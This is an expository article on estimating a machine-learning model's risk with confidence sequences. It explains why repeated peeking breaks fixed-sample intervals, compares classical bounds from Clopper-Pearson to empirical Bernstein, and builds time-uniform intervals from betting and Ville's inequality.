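# Confidence sequences from coin-betting: estimating a model's risk at any sample size

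## Estimating a model's risk, and what goes wrong when one keeps looking

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, that all contain an unknown quantity at once with a stated probability. The idea goes back at least to the statisticians Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967. Evaluators of machine-learning models use it to estimate a model's error rate while test results are still coming in. An ordinary confidence interval also estimates this rate, but its guarantee holds at only one sample size, which the evaluator has to choose before seeing any results. Several modern constructions start from an imaginary gambler who bets against every possible error rate. The interval consists of the rates against which the gambler has not won much.

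### Loss, risk and an interval for one sample size

Suppose a company has trained a classifier to flag spam and wants to know how often it errs. The company draws emails at random from the stream the classifier will face, and a person labels each one. The loss on an email is 0 if the classifier gets it right and 1 if it gets it wrong; tasks with partial credit give losses in between. The risk is the expected loss on a new email from the same stream. With losses of 0 and 1, the risk is the error rate, and each loss is a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability equal to the risk, as *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) sets out.

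The emails must be held-out data, meaning they played no part in building the classifier. A classifier can memorise its training emails, so its average loss on them may be far below its risk. Researchers call an interval computed from held-out losses a test bound. A test bound can be used to evaluate a finished classifier but not to help train one, a restriction that *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) traces to John Langford's work.

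Say the classifier gets 87 of the first 1,000 emails wrong. The running mean of the losses is 0.087, but a different 1,000 emails would have given a different number, so the company wants a margin around it. The textbook interval takes 1.96 standard errors on either side, which here gives 0.070 to 0.104. Its error level, written δ, is 0.05. If many teams each graded 1,000 random emails and computed this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the risk. The risk is the same fixed number for all of them, and only the intervals differ. An interval that contains the risk with probability at least 1 − δ at one sample size chosen in advance is a fixed-sample interval. (The textbook interval meets this standard only approximately. Others meet it exactly.)

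### Looking again

Suppose the company will deploy the classifier only if its risk is below 0.10, and the upper end of the interval is 0.104. Almost anyone would grade another hundred emails and recompute the interval, and then perhaps another hundred, until the upper end drops below 0.10.

That habit breaks the guarantee. Suppose the risk is exactly 0.10, so the claim "below 0.10" is false. Each time the company recomputes the interval, a run of easy emails may happen to pull the whole interval under 0.10. The company then stops and reports success; otherwise it continues and gets another chance. Later data dilute only the unlucky runs, because a lucky one ends the evaluation.

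Medical statisticians worked out the size of this effect half a century ago, because clinical trials have the same problem. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered a trial of two equally good treatments whose organisers run an ordinary 5% significance test at regular intervals. A 5% test finds a difference exactly when the 95% interval for the difference leaves out zero. His false-positive rates are therefore also the chance that at least one of a series of 95% intervals misses the truth:

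| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The figures assume normally distributed responses with a known variance, though Pocock reported broadly similar results for other responses and other patterns of testing. A simulation of a school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) nearly matched his result, with false positives in 37.6% of 20,000 simulated trials of 100 looks each.

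Model leaderboards have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined the standings 200 times. Fixed-sample ranking methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Repeated looking is also common in practice. Pocock surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials, and 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, most of them without any rule for when to stop. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, described web companies doing the same with live dashboards. They did not blame the users, who want to find real effects quickly and can check the data with no extra effort.

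The harm from repeated looks depends on the stopping rule. A company that stops only on good news makes errors in only one direction, so for a handful of looks its error rate is roughly half the rate in the table. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is harmless if the width depends only on the sample size, because the rule then picks the same sample size whatever the data, which is the same as choosing it in advance. But the textbook interval also narrows when the observed error rate is low, so a lucky run both lowers the estimate and ends the evaluation early. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) worry about stopping based on width in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where each query to the model costs money and the evaluator would like to stop as soon as the estimate is accurate enough.

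### Why the miss is certain in the end

The 100% in the last row of the table is exact and follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin flips in 1924. If σ is the standard deviation of a single loss, then with probability one the running mean differs from the risk by very nearly σ√(2 ln ln t / t) at infinitely many sample sizes t, and the difference exceeds that amount by any fixed percentage at only finitely many.

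An ordinary interval has a half-width of about c/√t for some constant c. The running mean keeps returning to distances of about σ√(2 ln ln t / t) from the risk, which is σ√(2 ln ln t)/c times the half-width. This ratio grows without limit, though very slowly. Once it exceeds 1, the interval is too narrow to cover those distances, so it misses the risk again and again. For the textbook interval, c is 1.96σ and the ratio passes 1 near t = 920. Many misses happen earlier by chance, as the table shows.

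Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into a theorem about intervals for an unknown probability. If a fixed-sample interval always contains the running mean and its greatest width shrinks like 1/√t, as is true of all the usual ones, then for a fair coin and small enough δ, the probability that the interval contains the true value at every sample size is zero. In their field, software estimates the behaviour of a random system by simulating it until the interval is tight enough. Most of the earlier papers reused the full error level at every check, so their correctness proofs do not hold.

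The same paper, however, reports an unsuccessful search for a case where the existing programs failed reliably, because those programs use Hoeffding's interval of 1963, which is very conservative, with half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)). For the spam classifier at a risk of 0.10, the ratio for Hoeffding's interval passes 1 only at a sample size with more than 12,000 digits. So an evaluator who peeks at a wide enough interval may come to no harm in any feasible experiment. But the fixed-sample theorem no longer guarantees the stated 5%, and the evaluator loses the protection by switching to a tighter interval to save data.

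### A guarantee for all sample sizes at once

Write C_t for the interval after t losses. A fixed-sample interval satisfies

for every t: P(risk ∈ C_t) ≥ 1 − δ,

and a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for every t: risk ∈ C_t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) emphasise in *Confidence Horizons* that the two conditions differ only in whether "for every t" stands outside or inside the probability. In the example of many teams that each grade their own random emails, the first condition, with "for every t" outside, means that 5% of the teams may hold a wrong interval at 1,000 emails and a partly different 5% at 1,100, and in the long run every team has been wrong at some point. Under the second condition, with "for every t" inside, 95% of the teams are never wrong. Statisticians also call the second guarantee time-uniform or anytime-valid.

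A stopping time, written τ, is a sample size picked by a rule that uses only the data seen so far. The rules "stop at 1,000" and "stop when the upper end first drops below 0.10" both give stopping times. "Stop just before the next error" does not, because it requires knowing a loss that nobody has observed yet.

Covering the risk at all sample sizes is equivalent to covering it at every stopping time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) state this equivalence in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, and Kueffner and colleagues prove it in a few lines. One direction is immediate because an interval that misses the risk at a stopping time τ misses it at some sample size, and for a confidence sequence the probability of any such miss is at most δ.

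For the converse, assume that the interval misses with probability at most δ at every stopping time. Let τ be the first sample size at which the interval misses the risk, or infinity if it never does, and cut it off at n by setting τₙ = min(τ, n). This τₙ is a stopping time. The company could not actually follow the rule, since it does not know the risk, but the risk is a fixed number and the first t losses settle whether C_t contains it. Whenever τ ≤ n, the interval at τₙ is one that misses. Hence

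P(τ ≤ n) ≤ P(the interval at τₙ misses the risk) ≤ δ.

This bound holds for every n. The events "τ ≤ n" increase with n, and their union is the event that the interval ever misses. The probability of the union is the limit of their probabilities, so it is also at most δ, which is the confidence-sequence condition.

The proof of the easy direction doesn't use the fact that τ depends only on the past, so the guarantee extends to any random time, as Howard and colleagues note. The company can grade 10,000 emails, look back over all the intervals and report the one that suits it best, and the chance that this interval is wrong is still at most δ.

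### The simplest repair

One can build a confidence sequence out of fixed-sample intervals by giving each sample size its own small share of the error level. At sample size t, compute the fixed-sample interval with error level δ/(t(t+1)) in place of δ. Since 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1), the shares add up to

δ(1 − 1/2) + δ(1/2 − 1/3) + δ(1/3 − 1/4) + … = δ.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance of ever missing is at most δ. Other schedules work if the shares sum to δ or less. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on testing claims about the inner workings of neural networks, uses 6δ/(π²t²) with Hoeffding's interval, which gives nearly the same widths.

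The repair is correct, but it makes the intervals much wider. It allows the interval at the thousandth email an error probability of only one in twenty million, which raises the half-width of Hoeffding's interval there from 0.043 to 0.094. To get back to 0.043, the company would have to grade about 5,700 emails instead of 1,000.

Much of the union bound's correction is unnecessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which the misses at different sample sizes never coincide. The samples of size 1,000 and 1,001 share all but one email, and their running means differ by less than a thousandth, so if one interval misses, the other almost certainly does too. Pocock's calculation takes this overlap into account when the number of looks is known in advance. For ten looks, it allows each test to be run at 1.06%, compared with 0.5% under the union bound. For twenty looks, the two figures are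 0.75% and 0.25%.

When the number of looks is unlimited, splitting δ over all sample sizes makes the intervals shrink more slowly than they could. Their width is of order √(ln t / t), while the best achievable order is √(ln ln t / t), as in the law of the iterated logarithm. At 10,000 emails, ln t is 9.2 and ln ln t is 2.2, though the constants also matter at such sizes. Kueffner and colleagues show that an evaluator can reach the better rate with the union bound alone by looking only at sample sizes that grow geometrically, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800. The drawback is that the evaluator gets no new interval between looks, and the gaps between looks keep doubling.

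A schedule whose shares of δ shrink too fast does far worse. If the evaluator looks after every email and halves the share each time, the shares still sum to δ, but the half-width of Hoeffding's interval never falls below 0.58, however much data comes in, which is too wide to rule out much. At least one published method for simulated systems used shares that shrink exponentially like this. To keep the good rate and still give an interval at every sample size, a method has to use the connection between neighbouring samples, and most such methods do this with the mathematics of fair bets.

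### What the losses have to satisfy

Independent random draws are enough for everything so far, but the betting methods need less. Write X_t for the loss on the t-th example and μ for the risk. Orabona and Jun (2022), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, assume only that

0 ≤ X_t ≤ 1 and E[X_t | X_1, …, X_{t−1}] = μ.

The first condition rules out rare, enormous losses, which could account for most of the risk without appearing in the sample. The second requires the expected next loss to be μ whatever has happened before. Other features of the losses, such as their spread, may depend on what came before.

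A stream in which spammers change tactics halfway through and a benchmark sorted from easy to hard both violate the second condition. A finite benchmark graded in random order without repeats also violates it, though less obviously, if the quantity of interest is the mean loss on that benchmark. Suppose the model would fail 100 of the 1,000 items and has already failed 60 of the first 500. Only 40 failures remain among the other 500, so the expected next loss has dropped from 0.10 to 0.08. Khosravi and Huo handle this case by adjusting the terms of each bet to account for the items that remain. An evaluator can instead satisfy the original condition by drawing items with replacement. If the items are a random sample from a larger population, the evaluator can also define the risk as the expected loss over that population, and the condition then holds without any adjustment.

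## Bounds for a sample size fixed in advance, 1934 to 2009

To measure how much a guarantee at every sample size widens an interval, we first need to know how narrow the interval can be when the evaluator looks at the data only once. By 2009, statisticians had several good bounds for this easier problem. The bounds make different assumptions about the losses, and on the same data one can give an interval three times as wide as another.

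The comparison uses two data sets. In Example A, a model answers 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and gets 50 wrong. In Example B, a grader gives partial credit on 100 answers; half of the losses are 0.2 and half are 0.4, so the average is 0.3. Below, n is the sample size, μ̂ the average observed loss, μ the risk, and m a candidate mean, a possible value of μ that the data may rule out. The error level δ is 0.05, usually split equally between the two ends of the interval.

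### Counting errors exactly

When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors k follows the binomial distribution, so the evaluator can compute exactly how surprising a given count would be under any candidate mean. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, built an interval from this. The upper limit is the m at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ/2:

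Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) m^j (1 − m)^{n−j} = δ/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The lower limit is the m at which k or more errors would have probability δ/2. Clopper and Pearson printed charts for finding the limits. Software now gets them from the beta distribution: the upper limit is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). In Example A the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%.

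The method needs independent losses with the same error probability. For right-or-wrong losses, the condition at the end of the previous section already implies this, because the expected next loss is the probability that the next answer is wrong.

The textbook interval for Example A, 3.6% to 6.4%, is almost the same as the exact one, but the textbook interval can be unreliable at low error rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the textbook 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.005. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, adds that the textbook interval has zero width when a classifier makes no errors on the test set. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit in that case is 1 − (δ/2)^{1/n}, which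 is 0.37% after 1,000 correct answers.

Clopper-Pearson intervals are somewhat too wide because error counts are whole numbers. The probability of k or fewer errors moves in jumps as k changes, so the interval usually contains the risk more than 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer approximate intervals unless someone insists on a strict guarantee. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, put a number on the waste. The expected length is about

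2z√(μ(1 − μ)/n) + 1/n, with z = 1.96,

and the extra 1/n is roughly the price of the guarantee. For an interval of total length 0.05 at a risk of 0.05, the evaluator needs 329 examples, where the first term alone would suggest 292. In Example A the extra length is a tenth of a percentage point, which seems a fair price for a guarantee that never drops to 79%. Shorter exact intervals exist, but Thulin points out that they have odd defects: with some of them the 90% interval can stick out of the 95% interval, and others can break into two pieces.

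None of this works for Example B, because infinitely many distributions on the range from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.3, and they give different probabilities to the observed average. Voráček and Orabona make the general point in *STaR-Bets* that inverting a distribution function requires knowing it.

### Hoeffding's two bounds

Graded losses therefore call for a bound on the probability in place of its exact value. Wassily Hoeffding published the standard ones in a 1963 paper, reprinted as *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). The simpler bound is the Hoeffding interval of the previous section,

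μ̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

To use either bound, the evaluator needs to know only that the losses lie between 0 and 1. The Bernoulli-KL bound is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality but less famous, though Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that it rests on an inequality from the same 1963 paper by Hoeffding. Both bounds are derived by the same argument, named after Herman Chernoff, who used it in 1952.

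Suppose the risk is μ, and ask how likely the average loss is to come out at or below some x smaller than μ. Pick any λ > 0. The average is at most x exactly when e^{−λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)} is at least e^{−λnx}. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. Applied here, with independent losses, it gives

P(μ̂ ≤ x) ≤ e^{λnx} · E[e^{−λX₁}] · … · E[e^{−λXₙ}].

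Each expectation still depends on the unknown distribution of the losses. But the curve e^{−λX} bends upwards, so between X = 0 and X = 1 it lies below the straight line joining its two end points:

e^{−λX} ≤ 1 − X + Xe^{−λ}.

The expectation of the right-hand side is 1 − μ + μe^{−λ}, whatever the distribution. This is also the exact value for a coin that comes up 1 with probability μ. (Independence is convenient but not essential. The same bound holds for each loss given the earlier ones, so one can take the expectations one at a time, starting from the last.) So

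P(μ̂ ≤ x) ≤ [e^{λx}(1 − μ + μe^{−λ})]ⁿ.

The left side does not involve λ, which leaves us free to choose the λ that makes the right side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^λ = μ(1 − x)/(x(1 − μ)), and after substitution

P(μ̂ ≤ x) ≤ e^{−n·kl(x, μ)}, where kl(x, μ) = x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − μ)).

The function kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins with means x and μ. It is zero when the means agree and grows as they move apart. The same argument with the signs reversed covers averages above μ. Allowing δ/2 for each side, the Bernoulli-KL interval consists of every candidate mean m with

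kl(μ̂, m) ≤ ln(2/δ)/n.

The end points have no closed-form formula, but a computer finds them quickly by bisection. In Example A the right-hand side is 0.00369, and kl(0.05, m) equals that value at the end points m = 3.3% and m = 7.1%.

Hoeffding's simpler interval follows from the inequality kl(x, m) ≥ 2(m − x)², which loosens the bound a lot when the risk is low. A coin's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), which is largest at μ = 1/2, and Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for that worst case whatever the observed average. For Example A the interval is 0.7% to 9.3%, with the same margin of 4.3 points that a model with 500 errors would get. Hoeffding's interval is also wider than the exact one in the middle of the range. For a weather classifier with 38 errors in 100 and an error level of 0.1, Langford gets 0.26 to 0.50 from Hoeffding's formula and 0.30 to 0.47 from the exact binomial calculation.

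The Bernoulli-KL interval is in turn wider than Clopper-Pearson on right-or-wrong losses, because its Chernoff argument uses Markov's inequality. At m = 7.1%, the upper end for Example A, that argument bounds the probability of 50 or fewer errors at 2.5%, while the exact binomial probability is 0.43%. Every bound of this type has the same defect, according to *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020). At z standard deviations from the mean, the argument overstates a normal tail by a factor of about √(2π(z² + 1)), or nearly 7 at z = 2.5. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved those inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added some of the missing factors.

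A factor of 7 in probability has only a modest effect on the width of the interval, which depends on the logarithm of the probability. But the intervals do fail much less often than they are allowed to. Kuchibhotla and Zheng simulated a coin with mean 1/4 at sample sizes up to 3,000, with an allowed failure rate of 5%, and Hoeffding's bound failed about 0.2% of the time.

### Bringing in the variance

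In Example B the Bernoulli-KL interval runs up to 0.432 and Hoeffding's to 0.436. The KL bound is barely tighter here because the straight-line step in its derivation replaces each loss with a coin of the same mean. A coin with mean 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the losses in Example B have a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL bound does not depend on the spread of the losses, so the interval would be the same if the model had failed 30 answers completely and got the other 70 right.

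Sergei Bernstein had found a way to use the variance long before Hoeffding; Waudby-Smith and Ramdas date his inequality to 1927. If σ² is the variance of a single loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n).

A refinement by George Bennett in 1962 gives this version a slightly better second term. The first term is proportional to the standard deviation and dominates in large samples, because the second falls like 1/n, much faster than the first. The second term allows for rare large losses, which can shift the average a good deal while adding little to the variance.

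If the evaluator knew that the variance in Example B is 0.01, the interval would be 0.261 to 0.339, with an upper margin less than a third of the KL bound's. But the evaluator usually doesn't know the variance. Without further knowledge, the only safe value is 1/4, the largest variance possible for losses between 0 and 1. With σ² = 1/4, the first term is exactly Hoeffding's margin.

Right-or-wrong losses are an exception, because their variance is μ(1 − μ). The evaluator can put m(1 − m) in place of σ² and keep every m that satisfies the inequality. For Example A this gives 3.3% to 7.4%, a little wider than the interval from the KL bound.

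### Measuring the variance from the same sample

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance in place of the true variance and adds a correction, because the sample variance can be too low. For example, a model that fails badly on one question in a thousand will often show no bad failure in a sample of a hundred.

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, proved such a bound while studying a gambler who chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. A machine with steady payoffs reveals its average quickly, and earlier experiments had shown that algorithms do better when they take this into account. With V for the average squared deviation from the sample mean, their bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

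|μ̂ − μ| ≤ √(2V ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n.

The name comes from Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein stopping*, who used the bound to decide when to stop sampling.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, found a new proof and slightly better constants. They wanted to choose among prediction rules, and argued that of two rules with the same low observed loss, the one with the steadier losses is the safer pick. Their bound is one-sided and uses the sample variance with divisor n − 1. For independent losses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

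μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof shows where the 7/3 comes from. It spends half of δ on Bernstein's inequality with the true variance. The other half goes to a separate inequality, which limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the measured one:

σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

The new bound comes from substituting this upper limit for σ in Bernstein's first term. The √V part becomes the new bound's variance term. The other part, multiplied by √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), contributes at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Bernstein's second term adds 1/3 to the coefficient of ln(2/δ)/(n − 1), for a total of 2 + 1/3 = 7/3. Six sevenths of the additive term therefore comes from the evaluator not knowing the variance.

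For a two-sided interval, one applies the bound once to the losses X and once to 1 − X, each at δ/2, which turns ln(2/δ) into ln(4/δ). The resulting intervals for both examples are:

| Method | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.7% to 9.3% | 0.164 to 0.436 |
| Bernoulli-KL | 3.3% to 7.1% | 0.187 to 0.432 |
| Bernstein, using the true variance | 3.3% to 7.4% | 0.261 to 0.339 |
| Audibert and colleagues | 1.8% to 8.2% | 0.149 to 0.451 |
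| Maurer and Pontil | 1.9% to 8.1% | 0.167 to 0.433 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.7% to 6.5% | does not apply |

(For Bernstein, the Example A entry uses m(1 − m) as above, and the Example B entry assumes that the true variance is known to be 0.01.)

In Example B, the upper limit from Maurer and Pontil is 0.433, no better than the KL bound, even though the losses hardly vary, which should favor an empirical Bernstein bound. The variance term contributes 0.030 to the margin of 0.133, and the additive term contributes 0.103. The upper and lower sides share the same inequality for the standard deviation, so δ has to cover only three events instead of four. Using this tightens the limit slightly, to 0.425 in Example B and 7.9% in Example A. The additive term still accounts for most of the margin in Example B.

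With losses like those in Example B, the additive term stays larger than the variance term until the sample reaches about 1,200, but the bound is useful before then. With 1,000 such losses instead of 100, the upper limits are 0.343 for Hoeffding, 0.340 for Bernoulli-KL and 0.320 for Maurer and Pontil, whose empirical Bernstein margin is half the KL margin. In samples of up to 58 losses, the empirical Bernstein margin is wider than Hoeffding's even if all the losses are identical and the measured variance is zero. Voráček and Orabona attribute this looseness to the wish for a simple formula, and newer methods that compute the interval numerically give much tighter bounds.

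For right-or-wrong losses, the two-sided Maurer-Pontil empirical Bernstein interval remains about 9% wider than the KL interval even in large samples, because it uses ln(4/δ) where the KL bound uses ln(2/δ). The mean of such losses determines their variance, so the KL bound already accounts for the variance without estimating it separately.

### Taking the better of two bounds

An evaluator with graded losses and a moderate sample size may not know in advance which of the two bounds will be narrower. Computing both at δ = 0.05 and reporting the narrower interval can raise the chance of missing the risk to as much as 10%, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing it and the two may miss on different samples.

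The standard remedy is to split δ and run each bound at 0.025. By the union bound, both intervals then contain the risk with probability at least 95%, so the evaluator can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. In Example B, splitting raises the KL upper limit to 0.444 and the Maurer-Pontil upper limit to 0.452, so even the lower of the two is worse than Hoeffding's limit at the full error level of 0.05. With 1,000 losses of the same kind, splitting raises the upper limit only from 0.320 to 0.322, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance which bound will be tighter.

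On right-or-wrong data, an evaluator can report the narrowest of the Clopper-Pearson, Bernoulli-KL and Hoeffding intervals without splitting the 5% error probability among them. Each bound is a loosened version of the one before, so the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the other two. The evaluator therefore always reports Clopper-Pearson, which misses the risk at most 5% of the time. The evaluator can also avoid the split by choosing one bound before seeing any losses. That choice can rely on an earlier test of a similar model, for instance, but not on the variance of the current losses.

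## From Ville's fair game to the regret argument, 1939 to 2019

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds hold at one sample size because their proofs apply Markov's inequality once, to a quantity computed from exactly n losses. A guarantee for all sample sizes needs a quantity that is updated with each loss and a bound on the highest value it ever takes. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is such a quantity, and Ville proved the bound in 1939.

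### A bet against one candidate mean

Take the spam classifier again, with 87 errors in 1,000 emails, and suppose somebody suggests that its risk is 0.12. A gambler who thinks this too high can bet against it. The gambler starts with wealth W₀ = 1, picks a betting fraction β before each email, and after seeing the loss X updates the wealth to

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + β_t(X_t − m)),

where m is the candidate mean, here 0.12. A negative β earns money when the loss is below m, and a positive β earns money when it is above. With β = −0.3, each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.036 and each error multiplies it by 0.736. If the risk really is 0.12, the average multiplier is 0.88 × 1.036 + 0.12 × 0.736 = 1, and the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. But this classifier made fewer errors than that, and after the 1,000 emails the gambler holds 1.036⁹¹³ × 0.736⁸⁷, or about 277.

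The gambler may not borrow, so the multiplier must never be negative. For a loss of 1 this requires β ≥ −1/(1 − m), and for a loss of 0 it requires β ≤ 1/m. Within that range the gambler can change β from email to email, as long as each choice depends only on past losses. Given the past, W_{t−1} and β_t are known numbers, so

E[W_t | X₁, …, X_{t−1}] = W_{t−1} · (1 + β_t(μ − m)).

When m equals the risk μ, the bracket is 1 and the expected next wealth equals the current wealth. The wealth is then a martingale, and its expectation is 1 after any number of bets. The calculation uses only the two conditions at the end of the first section, that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the expected next loss is always μ. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* that every non-negative martingale starting at 1 is a gambler's wealth in some fair game,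 so thinking in terms of gamblers loses no generality.

### Ville's inequality

A gambler in a fair game can get rich by luck, but probably not very rich. If W is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, then

P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts and whatever the betting strategy.

To prove this, give the gambler one more rule: as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, set β to zero and never bet again. The decision to quit uses only past losses, so this is still a legal strategy in a fair game, and the expected wealth after n bets is still 1. Let τ be the time at which the wealth first reaches 1/δ. If τ ≤ n, the gambler has quit and still holds at least 1/δ after n bets. In every other case the gambler holds at least zero. Hence

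1 = E[wealth after n bets] ≥ (1/δ) · P(τ ≤ n),

which gives P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ. The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so letting n grow extends the bound to the event that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ.

Markov's inequality gives the same δ for the wealth at a single sample size. The bound is no looser when it covers all sample sizes, because a gambler who stops betting once rich is still rich at the end. The union bound, by contrast, had to divide δ among the sample sizes.

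The bound can be slightly loose, because the proof ignores any money above 1/δ at the moment of crossing and any money left to a gambler who never reaches 1/δ. Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund showed in 1970 that the bound is exact for a martingale that moves continuously and converges to zero whenever it fails to cross. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, recounts that result and much of the history below, some of it from memory, since he was a graduate student in their department at the time.

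Jean Ville proved the inequality in his Paris thesis of 1939. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), he introduced martingales to improve on Richard von Mises' idea of a "collective", an infinite sequence whose frequencies stay the same under any rule for picking out some of its terms. Ville replaced von Mises' selection rules with betting strategies, and proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some strategy makes unlimited money if the event happens. Orabona and Jun quote Glenn Shafer's judgement that the thesis had almost no influence on mathematical statistics. Statisticians mostly learned the inequality from Joseph Doob's later work, and several of the papers below call it Doob's.

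### One gambler for every candidate mean

The company doesn't know μ, so it can't tell which game is fair. It can, however, imagine a separate gambler for every m between 0 and 1, all watching the same emails, and keep the candidates whose gambler has not yet reached 1/δ:

C_t = {m : W_i(m) < 1/δ for every i ≤ t}.

These sets form a confidence sequence. The risk μ is missing from some C_t only if the wealth of the gambler who bets against m = μ reaches 1/δ at some point, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that is at most δ.

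The company doesn't have to split δ among the infinitely many gamblers, because an error can occur in only one game, the fair one. All the other gamblers are betting against false claims, so when one of them gets rich, the company correctly discards a wrong candidate. The company doesn't need to know which game is fair, because it applies the same rule to all of them and the inequality holds for the fair one.

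A candidate that has left C_t never returns, even if its gambler later loses everything, so the sets never grow.

### Which fraction to bet

The confidence sequence is valid however the gamblers bet, provided they don't borrow or look ahead. If they always set β = 0, for example, it is valid but never excludes any value. Its width depends on how quickly the gamblers with false targets increase their wealth.

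Suppose all the gamblers use β = −0.3, as in the example. For a fixed negative β, wealth increases with m, so the bets exclude every candidate above some limit. After 1,000 emails with 87 errors, that limit is about 0.111. (Positive fractions would supply a lower limit.) This is a good result, but it depends on −0.3 happening to be close to the best fraction against m = 0.12 for a classifier that errs 8.7% of the time. The gambler betting against m = 0.10 stakes far too much, ends up with 0.68, and would keep losing money if the error rate stayed at 8.7%. The upper limit would then never fall below 0.101, however many emails the company graded, so the company could never rule out an error rate of 0.10.

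John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, had worked out the right fraction for a gambler who knows the true probabilities. His rule of 1956 maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth. Wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per bet, and over many bets the average term decides who gets rich. For right-or-wrong losses the best fraction is

β = (μ − m)/(m(1 − m)).

With μ = 0.087 and m = 0.10, Kelly's fraction is −0.144. The log-wealth then grows by about 0.00098 per email, so the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 3,100 emails. But Kelly's fraction depends on μ, which the company is trying to find.

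One solution is for the gambler to divide the starting unit into ten equal pots and run each with its own fixed fraction, −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −1, without moving money between them. The total wealth is the average of ten wealth processes that each start from 1. When m = μ, all ten are fair, so their average is fair too and Ville's inequality applies. The total is also at least a tenth of what the whole unit would have become at the best of the ten fractions, because the pot using that fraction holds that amount by itself.

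Against m = 0.12, the ten-pot gambler holds about 59 after the 1,000 emails, which is less than the 277 held by the gambler who bet everything at −0.3 but still enough to exclude 0.12. The upper limit is 0.116, compared with 0.111 for the single bet. In return, the pots with smaller bets keep growing against candidates closer to the true risk. At a steady 8.7% error rate, the ten-pot gambler reaches 20 against m = 0.10 after about 5,400 emails, later than Kelly's gambler but without needing to know the risk.

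Even the ten pots get stuck eventually, at around 0.091, because a fraction of −0.1 is too bold against anything closer. For the interval to close in on the risk, some of the money must go to fractions arbitrarily close to zero. The sum over pots then becomes an integral over a distribution F of fractions:

W_t = ∫ (1 + β(X₁ − m)) · … · (1 + β(X_t − m)) dF(β).

Statisticians call this construction the method of mixtures. For bets on a coin, Ville had already proved that mixtures of fixed bets are the only strategies whose final wealth does not depend on the order of the outcomes. Orabona and Jun came across the theorem in Ville's thesis and could find no earlier mention of it.

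### Robbins and the first confidence sequences

The statisticians who first built confidence sequences thought in terms of likelihood ratios rather than bets. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald had developed a test in which the statistician computes, after every observation, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another, and stops once the ratio is large or small enough. If the second hypothesis is true, this ratio is a martingale.

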